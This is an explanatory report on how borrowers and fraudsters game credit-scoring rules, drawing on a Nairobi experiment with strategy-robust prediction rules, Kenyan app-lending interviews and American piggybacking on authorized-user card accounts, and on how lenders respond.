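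For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107 cents, dropped the payment for texts received, and added a small penalty on evening texts, which are slightly harder to change. The payment for each call fell only slightly, to 0.542 cents.

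The method doesn't always reduce the weight on easily changed habits. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a case in which the people the decision-maker wants to reward are also the better manipulators. Manipulation then helps identify these people, and the standard rule's squared error falls from 24.6 to 20.5 when people respond to the rule. The robust rule is designed to use this information and reduces the error to 10.4. When the people the decision-maker wants to reward are the worse manipulators, the error is 80.1 under the standard rule and 29.5 under the robust rule. Because the experiment didn't involve borrowers, it can't show which case is closer to app lending.

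### What people did when they had to guess

Participants who faced an opaque rule changed their behavior, but often in the wrong direction. Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated effects on scored habits were in the direction the rule rewarded. 14.0% were statistically significant in that direction, and 21.1% were significant in the opposite direction. Among participants who could see the formula, 75.4% of the effects were in the rewarded direction, but only 16.7% were significant in that direction, and 3.5% were significant in the opposite direction.

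For example, the standard rule for the income target rewarded calls and penalised texts sent. Compared with unrewarded weeks, people who had to guess made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, while people who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant on its own.

If participants in the opaque groups had behaved as usual, about 5% of the estimated effects on their behavior should have been significant by chance. Instead, 35% were, so hiding the rule seems to have misdirected people more than it stopped them from trying. But the comparison weeks mostly came earlier in the study, and ordinary changes in phone use between those weeks and the Christmas season may explain some of the excess. The opaque groups were also larger for some comparisons, which makes significant results more likely.

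### How much accuracy the rules lost

The researchers measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), in dollars. For each person, they took the gap between the amount the rule paid and the amount that matched the person's true characteristic, on a scale from $0 to $10. They squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root. The table gives the error averaged over all the targets.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
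| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks without rewards | 3.660 | 3.737 |
| Rule in use, opaque | 3.780 | 3.710 |
| Rule in use, transparent | 4.641 | 4.130 |
| Model's forecast for a transparent rule | 7.777 | 4.018 |
| Only people never paid for the habits in the rule: opaque | 5.118 | 4.406 |
| Only people never paid for the habits in the rule: transparent | 4.682 | 4.113 |

In the main result (third row), the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's when participants could see the formula, and a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 5% and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.495), with only 74 to 90 people in each group.

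Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.780 to $4.641. Publishing the robust rule instead would give an error of $4.130, 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule. Björkegren and colleagues call the increase in error relative to the hidden standard rule the performance cost of transparency, and calculate that the robust method cuts it by 59%, with a standard error of 18.7 percentage points. Their 2020 version put the remaining increase at about 8%. The robust rule's error would be 11% higher when published than when hidden.

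The 23% figure is less certain than the ranking of the two rules. Some of the people who faced the final rules had earlier earned money for changing the same habits, and their responses had helped to set the cost estimates. When the researchers repeated the comparison without them, the robust rule still beat the standard one by 12% when both were transparent. But both rules now had higher errors when opaque than when transparent ($5.118 versus $4.682 for the standard rule). The standard rule's opaque figure has a standard error of $0.45, so this isn't evidence that disclosure helps, but it does mean that the estimated cost of disclosure depends on which participants are in the sample. The pooled error is an average over rules, so a rule with few participants left can change it a lot. This is probably why dropping about a seventh of the opaque observations had such a large effect.

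The choice of targets also favours a large effect. Björkegren and colleagues kept targets for which the standard and robust rules were "sufficiently different", a criterion that was not in their pre-analysis plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets unusually sensitive to manipulation. The average loss for a randomly chosen prediction task would probably be smaller.

The model forecast the robust rule's error well but overestimated the standard rule's, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are highly vulnerable to manipulation, so it doesn't need to forecast the exact size of the damage. When the model didn't allow for differences between people, it ranked the transparent rules no better than a model that assumes nobody responds at all.

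### Simpler remedies

A lender might drop any feature that people can easily change and train its model on the rest. Björkegren and colleagues used their estimated costs to simulate this for a transparent income rule. The standard rule had a predicted error of $3.876, compared with $3.602 for a rule limited to the harder-to-change half of the habits and $3.591 for the robust rule. Dropping the easier half therefore achieved about 96% of the robust rule's improvement. Björkegren and colleagues point out that this approach can leave a rule with too little information, but the income result suggests that a lender with many features could get most of the benefit.

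Anyone building a robust rule would still have to know which features are easy to change. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for various habits. One worker said that if the app paid by the second for calls, he would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The correlation between the guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, a robust income rule built on the guesses had a predicted error of $3.644, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement over the standard rule that measured costs gave. The guesses did not improve predictions of intelligence.

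Most lenders rely on secrecy and retraining instead. To show how retraining can fail, Björkegren and colleagues simulated a population in which half of the people can manipulate their features ten times as easily as the rest. One of the three features is by far the best predictor and also the easiest to change. A rule trained on data from before anyone manipulates gives that feature a weight of 3.01 and has a squared error of 0.25. Once the rule is in use, the people who manipulate easily raise the feature by about 30 times its natural standard deviation, and the error rises to 4,198.

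Retraining on the new data cuts that weight to almost zero and moves it to the other two features. People then manipulate those, and the error is 1,491. The next round moves the weight back to the best predictor, and the error rises to 4,215. After 1,000 rounds the rule is still alternating, as in the earlier example of retraining, with errors of about 8,400 and 1,100. The training error never rises above 2 in the rounds shown, so a lender that checked each new model only against its training data would not notice the problem.

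The robust rule's error is 6.86. The simulation's parameters imply that predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 10, so even the robust rule explains less than a third of the variation. Retraining also works much better if the lender keeps its old data. When Björkegren and colleagues retrained on all the data collected so far, in the appendix, the error fell from 1,491 to 10.1 in the next round and eventually settled at 7.19. The endless cycle therefore occurs because the parameters are extreme and the lender discards each round's data. A lender that pooled its data would end up with an error close to the robust rule's, after two rounds of very large errors.

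The researchers also simulated retraining with the costs and habits measured in Nairobi. The retrained rule nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence eventually performed worse than if it had never been retrained.

### How far the results carry over to lending

The experiment offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings, but under the formula quoted above, ten extra calls earned only 5 shillings, before the cost of airtime. Given the estimated costs, a typical participant facing the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts, make one more call and gain about 5 shillings. A borrower working her way up Tala's limits could have much more to gain, even after accounting for repayment. In this respect, the experiment probably understates how much people would manipulate a lender's score.

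A regression on ten phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The researchers attribute this to a small, fairly similar group of people observed for a short time. Weak predictors get small weights, which give people little reason to change their habits. The phone records that Björkegren and Grissen used were much better at predicting repayment, so a lender's weights and its losses from manipulation could be larger.

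The weak prediction also makes the percentages harder to interpret. On the intelligence target, paying everyone the same amount would give an RMSE of at most $5.00, and the standard rule's expected error was $4.97 even before anyone responded to it. Averaged over the targets, the transparent standard rule probably did worse than paying everyone the same, unless the phone data explained more than about a third of the variation in the other targets. A lender in that position should stop using the features, whether or not it discloses its rule.

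Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the target usually changed with the next one. Participants had little chance to see a payment, work out what had caused it and try again, as app borrowers can with every loan. The small loss under opaque rules may therefore apply better to people who are new to a score than to people who have had one for two years. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. But the short challenges may overstate how much ordinary borrowers would change their behavior, because people can keep up habits for a week, such as hardly texting, that they would abandon over a few months.

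Because no one borrowed anything, the experiment can't show any effect on repayment. Participants' responses also couldn't change the traits the app was predicting. Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, for example, so every response to the rules was manipulation. If a lender publishes a rule that scores punctual repayment or a steady wallet balance, borrowers may become somewhat more creditworthy by following it, so the experiment probably overstates the harm of disclosing such rules. It understates the harm if the easiest response is to take out a second loan to repay the first, which makes default more likely.

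The transparent condition also gave participants far more help than a borrower is likely to get. They had a walk-through at the Busara office and a practice challenge, then saw an exact formula with three features and a calculator that worked out their earnings. A commercial model might combine thousands of features in ways no short formula could describe, and a lender legally required to give the main reasons for a refusal would reveal much less than the formula did. The accuracy lost in the transparent condition is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of the loss from requiring lenders to give such reasons, at least for stakes this small.

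## Surveys and interviews: what borrowers believe raises their limit

Unlike participants in the Nairobi experiment, app borrowers can test their guesses about a hidden rule with each new loan. Kenyan borrowers usually tell researchers that saving regularly, borrowing often and repaying early raise their limit. Lenders' staff have confirmed parts of this. Most of the evidence comes from small interview studies, so it shows what some borrowers believe and try, but rarely whether a tactic works or how many people use it.

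### What borrowers say they do

The fullest account is a 2019 study of Kenya, for which MicroSave interviewed 50 borrowers in towns and rural areas and watched 21 active users work through loan applications. Of the 50, 48% had a business, 42% had incomes under $100 a month, and about 60% had taken at least two digital loans in the past year.

These borrowers were regular users of M-Shwari and of KCB M-PESA, which KCB offers with Safaricom. Most had started with a limit below $10, which many thought too small to be useful. To raise it, most borrowed regularly and repaid early. Some also saved more and made more payments through M-PESA, Safaricom's mobile money service. Younger borrowers used promotions that gave customers an interest-free loan for referring a friend, and they expected their limit to rise as well.

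Business owners had the most success raising their limits, while young people, casual labourers and the unemployed saw theirs rise slowly or hardly at all. MicroSave calls saving, frequent borrowing and early repayment the "key determinants" of the limit, but its evidence is what borrowers said. It doesn't report how many people used each tactic, or compare their limits with those of people who used none. Business owners may have done better simply because more money passed through their accounts. A borrower who saves, repays on time and then gets a higher limit can't tell which of the two caused it.

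In *Where Credit Is Due*, an earlier MicroSave study, Mustafa, Wachira and colleagues (2017) heard about the same tactics from 32 low-income borrowers in Nairobi and Meru. Some had saved repeatedly and repaid small loans promptly until they qualified for larger loans than their incomes could support. Others did this without getting a higher limit. Rose, a 35-year-old entrepreneur, saved regularly but saw no increase, and thought lenders shouldn't link savings to borrowing at all. The researchers wanted to know why people default, and 27 of the 32 had done so, so the study can't show how often a higher limit ends in default.

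The most detailed description of a single tactic comes from the Kenya Financial Diaries, a study of 298 households. About 9% of them had taken up M-Shwari by the end, and only a third of those had managed to get a loan. Gubbins and Totolo, in *Digital Credit in Kenya*, quote a researcher's note about one borrower, Eli. Whenever someone paid Eli by M-PESA, he moved all the money into his M-Shwari account and withdrew it a few minutes later. He explained that "they will look at how much and how many times I deposit". His limit had risen from 2,000 to 2,300 shillings. The increase fits his theory, but he was also taking out loans, and repaying them could also have raised his limit.

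The best figure for how many people save in order to borrow comes from a 2016 survey of 1,009 farmers in central and western Kenya by the AgriFin Accelerate programme, which Mustafa and colleagues reproduce. Of the farmers who saved with M-Shwari, 20% said they had chosen it for easy access to credit. The share was the same for KCB M-PESA, but only 4% for ordinary M-PESA wallets. The question was about access to credit, not larger loans, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people save to raise a limit.

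*A Digital Credit Revolution* summarises much larger surveys, in which CGAP, an organisation that works on poor people's access to finance, and its local partners interviewed more than 3,000 Kenyans and 4,500 Tanzanians. More than a third of phone owners in Kenya and a fifth in Tanzania had used digital credit. The summary covers who borrows, what they use the money for and whether they repay. Its figures can show how many people might have a reason to study their limit, but it doesn't cover how many do.

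### Where the beliefs come from

Borrowers learn much of what they believe about raising their limits from the lenders. Most of the people MicroSave interviewed understood how to raise their limits because lenders constantly told them in marketing messages. KCB M-PESA ran promotions that waived interest for customers who repaid on the same day, and one borrower said this encouraged them "to borrow more and repay early". Tala grouped customers into bronze, silver and gold according to how much they had borrowed. A borrower in the 2017 study said he received many text messages telling him his current limit.

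In 2014, Safaricom advised customers to save with M-Shwari during the year so that by the next January "your loan limit will have increased". Donovan and Park (2022) quote this advice in *Knowledge/Seizure*. It was one of the company's tips for surviving "Njaanuary", a pun that combines January with *njaa*, the Swahili word for hunger. Donovan and Park interviewed 25 borrowers in 2019, after many years of research in Kenya, and also collected Safaricom's newspaper advertisements.

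Lenders that use rising limits to enforce repayment need customers to know that repaying can raise their limit. They have less reason to reveal scoring features that anyone can fake, but they sometimes do. As Donovan and Park note, Tala's founder told the *Financial Times* in 2016 that people who list their contacts by both first and last names are more likely to repay. A borrower who read this could add surnames to her contacts in an evening without becoming more likely to repay.

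The press mostly repeats what lenders say. K24 Digital's *How to game mobile money lenders to increase your loan limit*, from about 2019, says apps read contacts and messages, but its only real advice is to repay promptly. A columnist in the *Daily Nation*, a Kenyan newspaper, praised Tala in January 2019 and reminded readers to pay their debts.

Borrowers learn the practical details from friends. MicroSave found that women and people on low incomes relied heavily on their peers, and borrowers who read with difficulty got friends to show them how to apply. Friends can also compare offers. According to Mustafa and colleagues, one trader tried KCB M-PESA because a friend had got $500, and received $250. *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (Donovan and Park, 2019) describes debt as a common topic in Kenya's pubs and WhatsApp groups. But the women MicroSave interviewed often hid their digital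 loans even from their partners.

Rejected applicants learn the least about lenders' decisions. Mustafa and colleagues asked five people to apply for loans while the researchers watched. Sharon, a bartender who had never had a loan, did not know why Branch, an app lender, turned her down. Belinda, a security guard earning $100 a month, did not know why she had earlier failed to qualify for M-Shwari and for Equity Bank's phone loan, and she had given up applying. When she tried Equity again for the study, the bank told her to start saving with it, but she couldn't because she had to withdraw her whole salary as soon as it arrived.

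If Equity also counted deposits, Eli's method would have suited her better because it requires no spare money. Saving is easy for some borrowers and impossible for others. In the theory, this kind of unequal ability makes a feature less informative, although here it may also reflect a real difference in who can repay.

Showing people their score doesn't always help. Zidisha, another app in the study, displayed applicants' credit scores so they could follow their progress. Sharon found the app's information confusing, and the number of steps irritated her. Credit bureaus also let Kenyans check their scores by text message, and Donovan and Park think this encourages people to behave in ways that appeal to lenders.

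### What lenders' staff say about these beliefs

Interviews with people who build credit scores can help show whether borrowers' beliefs are right. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, describe nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi in 2025, including interviews with 30 people who work in credit scoring or related fields. A data scientist at one of Kenya's largest banks told them that customers had worked out, correctly, that frequent account use raised their limits. The bank responded by capping the increase that account activity could bring.

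The bank now bases 85% of its final score on a credit bureau's score and 15% on its own. If account activity counts only in the bank's own score, and both scores run from 0 to 100, activity can add at most 15 points. The bank also checks what each customer can afford, and might lend 1,000 shillings to someone who can afford 1,500. So customers can learn an opaque rule well enough to make a bank change it. The data scientist didn't say how many customers had done this or how much more they had been able to borrow.

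A start-up that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot made the same assumption as these customers when it built its first model, which relied mostly on how much money had passed through a person's account in the past six months. An employee recalled that only about 20% of borrowers repaid, even though the loans were as small as 500 shillings. People with a lot of money passing through their accounts often had loans from five or six lenders and didn't mind small penalties. Moonshot learned that high income was often not the best predictor of repayment. A borrower who keeps her account busy to raise her limit may therefore be improving something that a lender already gives less weight.

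There is better evidence for the belief that repayment raises the limit. Moonshot gives smaller loans at first to customers it considers risky, and raises the amount if their behaviour improves.

Borrowers' tactics may matter little if a data analyst who spoke to Donovan and Park is right. The analyst said that, after a lender's early analysis, a few signs of wealth, such as spending on airtime or owning an iPhone, are mostly enough to predict who will repay. This would help explain why business owners did best in MicroSave's interviews. But a score with few features is easier for borrowers to learn. Practitioners told Mwesigwa and colleagues that they usually aimed for fewer than 20 features, and the Moonshot employee dismissed claims of thousands as a "PR exercise".

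What borrowers learn can also go out of date. One large bank had at least 25 scoring models, a separate one for each product, and updated those for existing customers every month. A tactic that worked for one loan might not work for another, or might stop working by the next month. Other people's behavior may also affect a borrower's limit. Phone companies reissue unused numbers, and an engineer who had worked for a large phone company said that a single number might have had six or seven owners, many of whom had taken digital loans. If a lender identifies people by their numbers, a new owner's limit could partly reflect what previous owners did.

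### Which tactics make borrowers safer

Mustafa et al. and MicroSave use "gaming" for everything people do to raise their limits, including saving and repaying on time. The term covers both improvement and manipulation, which the table separates. It doesn't indicate whether a tactic works.

| Tactic | Type | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving each payment into savings and straight out again | Manipulation | Nothing stays in the account |
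| Leaving savings with the lender | Improvement | The lender can take them if the borrower doesn't repay |
| Repaying early out of earnings | Improvement | The borrower gets used to setting money aside |
| Repaying early with borrowed money | Manipulation | The debt moves to someone else |
| Taking loans only to build a record | Manipulation | The borrower pays fees and is no safer |
| Putting more money through M-PESA | Depends on the money | It may be new income, existing cash sales or the same money going in circles |
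| Referring friends during promotions | Neither | The lender is paying for new customers |

Leaving savings in an M-Shwari account really does make a customer a safer borrower. Under M-Shwari's terms, the savings are security for the loan, and Donovan and Park report that the lender takes them if the loan is still unpaid after about two months. Eli's deposits leave nothing to take. But borrowing this way can be expensive. Someone with 2,000 shillings in savings who borrows another 2,000 for a month pays 150 shillings in fees, even though her own money secures the loan.

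Prompt repayment is much harder to judge, because the lender can't see where the money came from. Gubbins and Totolo analyse a 2017 phone survey of 3,129 Kenyans in which 16% of digital borrowers said they had borrowed to repay a digital loan. Even Alfred, the model customer whom Mustafa and colleagues label the "Repayer", borrowed from a friend when he had no money for a repayment. Such a loan may carry no interest and do no harm, but it makes Alfred's repayment record look better than his cash flow.

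Frequent borrowing may raise a limit even if it is not evidence of creditworthiness. Another analyst told Donovan and Park that by the time a lender offers a repeat customer a large loan, the fees she has already paid cover the risk. At 7.5% a month, for example, a customer who takes twelve one-month loans of 1,000 shillings in a row pays 900 shillings in fees, almost enough to cover the loss if she defaults on the next one. A lender could therefore reward frequent borrowing because it is profitable, and borrowers could be right that it raises their limit but still gain little from it.

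Many frequent borrowers aren't trying to raise their limit. *Fintech Loans Leave a Trail of Pain in Western Kenya* (Pulitzer Center, 2022) describes Zephania Khamasi, a security guard in Kisumu who earned 7,000 shillings and said he had borrowed from Branch nine times. His salary was going to repayments, so he had to keep borrowing to get by. In the lender's records, he could look much like someone who took nine loans to build a score.

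M-PESA payments complicate the definition of manipulation. A trader who wants a higher limit might ask customers who used to pay cash to pay her by M-PESA. This counts as manipulation because it doesn't make her any likelier to repay. But the lender now sees sales that were always real, and may predict her repayment better as a result. Moving the same 2,000 shillings back and forth between cousins would produce similar records but make the prediction worse. A bank that caps the effect of account activity limits the influence of both the real sales and the transfers between cousins.

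Applicants could also lie. Mustafa and colleagues noticed that the apps asked for people's income but seemed unable to check it. K24 Digital points out that lending only small amounts to new customers limits the damage.

### Avoiding automatic deductions

Borrowers respond to how lenders collect repayments as well as to how lenders score them. Safaricom's overdraft, Fuliza, lends customers money when their M-PESA balance is too low for a payment, and Safaricom automatically takes the repayment from money that later reaches the wallet. Fuliza lent 288 billion shillings in the first half of 2022, so these deductions affect many people.

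In much of western Kenya, according to the Pulitzer Center report, people now check whether someone is in debt before sending them money. If so, they send it to a "clean" wallet that no lender can deduct from, which may belong to a friend or relative or be registered to the borrower's second SIM card. A 25-year-old shopkeeper described the practice in *Terms and Conditions (Do Not) Apply* (2025), an interview study with 17 people in Nairobi, Mombasa and the countryside around Eldoret. He had two M-PESA accounts, one with a Fuliza debt, and had to be careful which number he gave to people sending him money.

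Neither source shows how common this is. The Pulitzer Center report points out that Kenya had 70.3 million mobile money wallets for 25 million adults, but people have several SIM cards for many reasons. The borrowers it quotes by name describe expensive loans and debt collectors, and none says they have switched wallets. The 2025 study recruited people who had experienced or witnessed harm involving technology, so their experiences were probably worse than most.

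Some of them had bought second numbers for another reason, to escape calls from lenders and scammers. Younger participants tended to do this, while older ones, who had often kept the same number since their first phone, ignored the calls. Kenyan borrowers also told Kim and Duvendack (2025) about aggressive debt collection and the distress it caused.

Other responses to collection rest on misunderstandings. One borrower Mustafa and colleagues interviewed deleted lenders' text messages as soon as they arrived to avoid being caught by the credit bureau. Some thought the bureau was part of the police. Another planned to wait five years for the bureau to clear a debt of less than $10, although it does so only if the borrower has paid it. Cate, a beautician, stopped saving with M-Shwari after lenders reported her to a bureau, perhaps because she saw no further point in building a good record.

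Using a second wallet to avoid deductions is neither manipulation nor improvement, because the borrower isn't trying to get a better score. *Terms and Conditions (Do Not) Apply* notes that a new number doesn't erase anyone's financial history or make them eligible for a larger loan. But a second wallet weakens the control over payments that helps make Safaricom's loans safe. Donovan and Park cite figures showing that by 2018 borrowers repaid 94% of Safaricom's loans, compared with 71% of loans from lenders that did not use its data and collection systems. They attribute this gap largely to Safaricom's power to seize money, but Safaricom also has better data and may have different customers.

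Avoiding deductions probably also distorts the records that lenders use for scoring. When a borrower asks customers to pay into her sister's wallet, her own wallet shows a drop in income even if she earns as much as before. A model trained on such records could learn that shrinking deposits predict default, when some of them shrank only because borrowers already in debt wanted to keep the lender from taking the money. The model might then cut the limits of people who moved their payments for unrelated reasons, such as a cheaper service.

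## Lenders' records and the trade in better scores

Interviews can show what borrowers try, but only lenders and credit bureaus have the records that would show how often it works, and they rarely publish them. Most public cases involve either a fraudster or a company that sold better scores. The best measurements come from the United States, where economists at the Federal Reserve had a national sample of credit files.

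### Learning a rule with 30 SIM cards

In September 2015, Bloomberg described "a scam artist" with 30 SIM cards who took $30,000 from an African lender in a day. According to the passage that Björkegren and colleagues quote, he spent several months using the cards to produce different sets of phone data, and worked out the lender's rule from its approvals.

Participants in the Nairobi experiment had less than a week with each hidden rule and one phone to test it on. This man had 30 phone numbers, so he could use each one differently and compare how the lender responded. If he borrowed only on those numbers, he got an average of $1,000 on each. That is more than three times Tala's largest loan in about 2019, so he had probably either repaid enough loans to raise his limits or opened many more accounts once he knew how to get approved.

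The usual models of manipulation leave out the work of finding out what the rule is. This man had to do a lot of that work, but only once, and he could then use what he had learned on every account. An ordinary borrower who spent months on the same research would gain one larger loan. Learning a rule is therefore most worthwhile for people who can use it many times or sell it to others.

Secrecy seems to have delayed him by a few months. Retraining could not have stopped him on the day, because a lender learns that a loan has gone bad only after it falls due.

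### Stolen identities, bought records and ordinary tactics

Lenders tend to call all of this fraud, but different kinds of deception leave different traces.

| | What is false in the lender's data | Who owes the money | What could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity fraud | The applicant is not the person named | A victim, or nobody the lender can find | Checking the applicant's identity |
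| Bought signal | A good record that somebody else earned | The borrower | Finding that this kind of record no longer predicts repayment |
| Ordinary limit-raising | Often nothing | The borrower | Comparing repayment among people with similar records |

GSMA's *Leading lender steps up detection of fraudulent digital loans* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade association, describes identity fraud at a European lender. Fake brokers who claimed to work with the lender persuaded people to hand over personal details, then applied for loans in their names. If the lender sent a one-time password to the victim's phone, the fraudsters sometimes moved the victim's number to a new SIM card to intercept it.

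A better scoring rule would not prevent this kind of fraud, because the victim may well be creditworthy and the score can be accurate even when the money goes to someone else. The World Bank's *Digital security and fraud* lists SIM swaps, phishing and fake lenders' websites among the risks of digital credit, and these also target customers' money or data rather than the scoring rule. A lender's fraud total could therefore double without any change in the number of borrowers gaming their scores.

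The man with the SIM cards doesn't fit neatly into one row. He learned the rule by trial and error, as ordinary borrowers do, but seems to have used it to borrow money he never meant to repay.

### Renting a place on a stranger's credit card

The best-measured trade in better credit scores grew out of an American rule meant to help married women. A credit card holder can name an "authorized user", who may spend on the card but has no legal duty to pay the bill. In the 1970s, women complained that lenders reported accounts they shared with their husbands under the husband's name alone. Since 1975, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required lenders to report spouses who are authorized users, and to consider those accounts when a spouse applies for credit.

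Lenders generally reported every authorized user without marking which ones were spouses, so the companies that build credit scores couldn't distinguish spouses from strangers. Even a newly added user's file showed the account's whole history. In 2007, companies began selling places on these accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. A customer paid a fee, part of which went to a card holder with a good record, who added the customer to the account. The customer never received the card or its number.

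Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much a customer could gain. They had about 300,000 credit records from the bureau TransUnion as of June 2003, of which 232,467 held enough information to score. They did not have access to commercial formulas, so they used a model that Federal Reserve staff had built by imitating the industry's methods. Its scores are percentiles, so someone with a score of 40 ranks above about 40% of the people scored.

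Avery and colleagues added one imaginary card to every credit file. The card had been open since March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They set its age and limit at the 90th percentile of real accounts because they wanted a score gain close to the largest possible.

| Credit file before the extra card | Average score before | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 50 | 6.9 |
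| Oldest account less than two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| Three to five accounts | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 |

One old account makes up most of the evidence in a nearly empty credit file. Adding such an account could move a person with two accounts or fewer past almost a fifth of the scored population overnight, without any change in income or habits. But about 7% of this group lost more than 2.5 points. The model uses a separate formula for files with two accounts or fewer, so the extra account may have moved some of these people to a less favourable formula.

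Lenders often sort applicants into bands, so Avery and colleagues also counted how many people would change band. More than a quarter of the 56,000 people in the lowest band, subprime, would have moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers would have become prime. About half of subprime borrowers with very few accounts would have moved up at least one band. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers who had fallen behind on payments at least twice in the past two years would have reached near-prime.

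This last figure matters because the companies advertised to people with poor credit histories. An old account can add history to an empty file, but it can't remove missed payments. The customers most likely to pay may therefore have gained the least. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later brought a case against a credit repair company, and FICO, whose score most American lenders use, provided expert testimony. FICO's simulations showed that adding clean, established accounts to low-scoring files rarely lifted them into the 700s quickly. FICO has an interest in showing that its score is hard to game, but its result agrees with the Federal Reserve's.

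According to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, being added to the account of someone with a better record could raise a score by up to 400 points under older versions of FICO. The FICO scale runs from 300 to 850, so a gain that large can only occur in extreme cases.

### The same entry can be true or false

Real authorized users gained very little. Just over a third of the people in the sample were on someone else's account, which raised their scores by an average of 0.49 points, with a median change of zero. People mostly join the accounts of relatives whose finances resemble their own. The accounts that people under 30 had joined were about five years old on average, compared with 16 years for the hypothetical account.

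Renting a place on a stranger's card and being added to a parent's card both give a person credit for payments that somebody else made. Avery and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what happens afterwards. A parent may help with a bill, and a spouse may manage the household's money, so the cardholder's record can help predict whether the authorized user will repay. A stranger who has sold a place on a card will not help with bills. The scoring model treats the two files the same way, which is the loss of information that Frankel and Kartik describe.

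Access to the free version was also unequal. Only 19.9% of Black people in the sample were authorized users, compared with 39.5% of white people, although the imaginary account would have raised Black people's scores more (7.5 points versus 5.5). People without a relative to add them had more to gain from paying a stranger. A company that discounts only the rented accounts therefore preserves an advantage for people with well-off families, even if the bought records are inaccurate.

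### What the score makers did

Fair Isaac, the company now called FICO, announced in 2007 that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorized users. American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes* quotes the company as saying that major lenders had complained about the trade. TransUnion's own model and VantageScore, a rival to FICO, already ignored authorized users.

In 2008 the company changed its mind, which delayed the new formula by at least a few months, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. In a press release, *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, the company estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users and noted that lenders had a legal duty to consider spouses' accounts. It said it had found a way to limit the effect of "intentional tampering"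 while still letting genuine users benefit, but it did not explain how. The new formula gave authorized user accounts much less weight than earlier formulas had.

Avery and colleagues estimated how removing all authorized-user accounts would affect their model's accuracy. They refitted the model without these accounts and tested it on loans that people opened in the second half of 2003. Their main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any score cutoff, between the percentage of bad borrowers below the cutoff and the percentage of good borrowers below it. It fell from 57.1 to 57.0, so removing the accounts would make almost no difference to the lender.

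Authorized users' scores fell by only 0.30 points on average, but those with two or fewer accounts of their own lost 5.21 points, and those whose oldest account was less than two years old lost 4.35. Authorized-user information was also more useful for predicting repayment in these groups. The honest people harmed by the ban would therefore be those with little other evidence to offer, and their files looked just like those of the cheats with the most to gain.

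The records date from 2003 and 2004, before the rental companies appeared, so the test measures how useful authorized-user accounts were for predicting repayment when few people had a reason to fake them. Once renting became common, the accounts would have predicted repayment less well, and lenders would have lost even less by removing them. Removing them would still have hurt a young widow with one card of her own about as much.

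Lenders decide for themselves when to adopt a new formula, and a TransUnion director told American Banker that adoption can take years. Meanwhile, a rented account would still have had its full effect at any lender using an old version.

### What app lenders do, and who pays for it

App lenders have a wider choice of data than American credit bureaus, but each defence they use costs some honest borrowers something.

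The European lender in the GSMA case study now asks phone companies whether an applicant's details match their records. MyBucks, a Luxembourg-based lender that started in South Africa, told American Banker some years ago that phone companies would confirm basic identity details for it without handing over personal information. These identity checks work well against stolen identities but don't detect a borrower who moves her own money in circles under her own name. They also probably fail some honest applicants, such as a woman whose SIM card is registered to her brother.

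A lender can also look for unusual numbers of SIM cards. In African Business' *Banks and fintechs drive surge in AI-approved loans* (2025), an interviewee named Ssebunnya describes someone putting ten SIM cards into one phone in a month, and says AI can judge whether this is fraud or a legitimate use. Such a check might have exposed the man with 30 SIM cards if he had used only a few phones. But some Kenyan borrowers keep a second number to escape scammers or debt collectors, and phones pass between relatives. The article doesn't report how often the software is right.

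Repeated requests for documents can leave a careful but slow lender with worse customers. Ashok Hariharan, the founder of the Indian identity-checking company IDfy, told Business Standard (*Credit history won't decide a loan on its own anymore*, 2026) that good borrowers usually have other options, so some leave when a lender keeps asking for paperwork. Those who stay often have fewer choices. Most of the borrowers his company spoke to had resubmitted documents at least once. Hariharan sells faster checks, so he has a reason to stress this, but the effect is plausible and would also apply to lenders that add checks to catch gaming.

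Numida, a Ugandan lender, caps loans to new customers and runs automatic fraud flags. The telecoms-risk website Commsrisk reports that these flags can block a later loan before it is paid out, based on the customer's use of the app. Low caps make manipulation less profitable, but they also apply to honest newcomers, who may need more.

Small loans can be expensive for the lender too. In TechCabal's *The age of lending to strangers is ending* (2026), Kenn Abuya cites Kenyan central bank data from two years earlier showing that more than 80% of the money lent in loans under 1,000 shillings was non-performing. Larger loans did better. Part of this pattern would appear even if small borrowers were fairly reliable, because loans of a few weeks leave the books when repaid while unpaid ones stay, and because lenders give larger loans mostly to people who have already repaid small ones. Even so,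 in practice the customers who pay their fees cover the losses.

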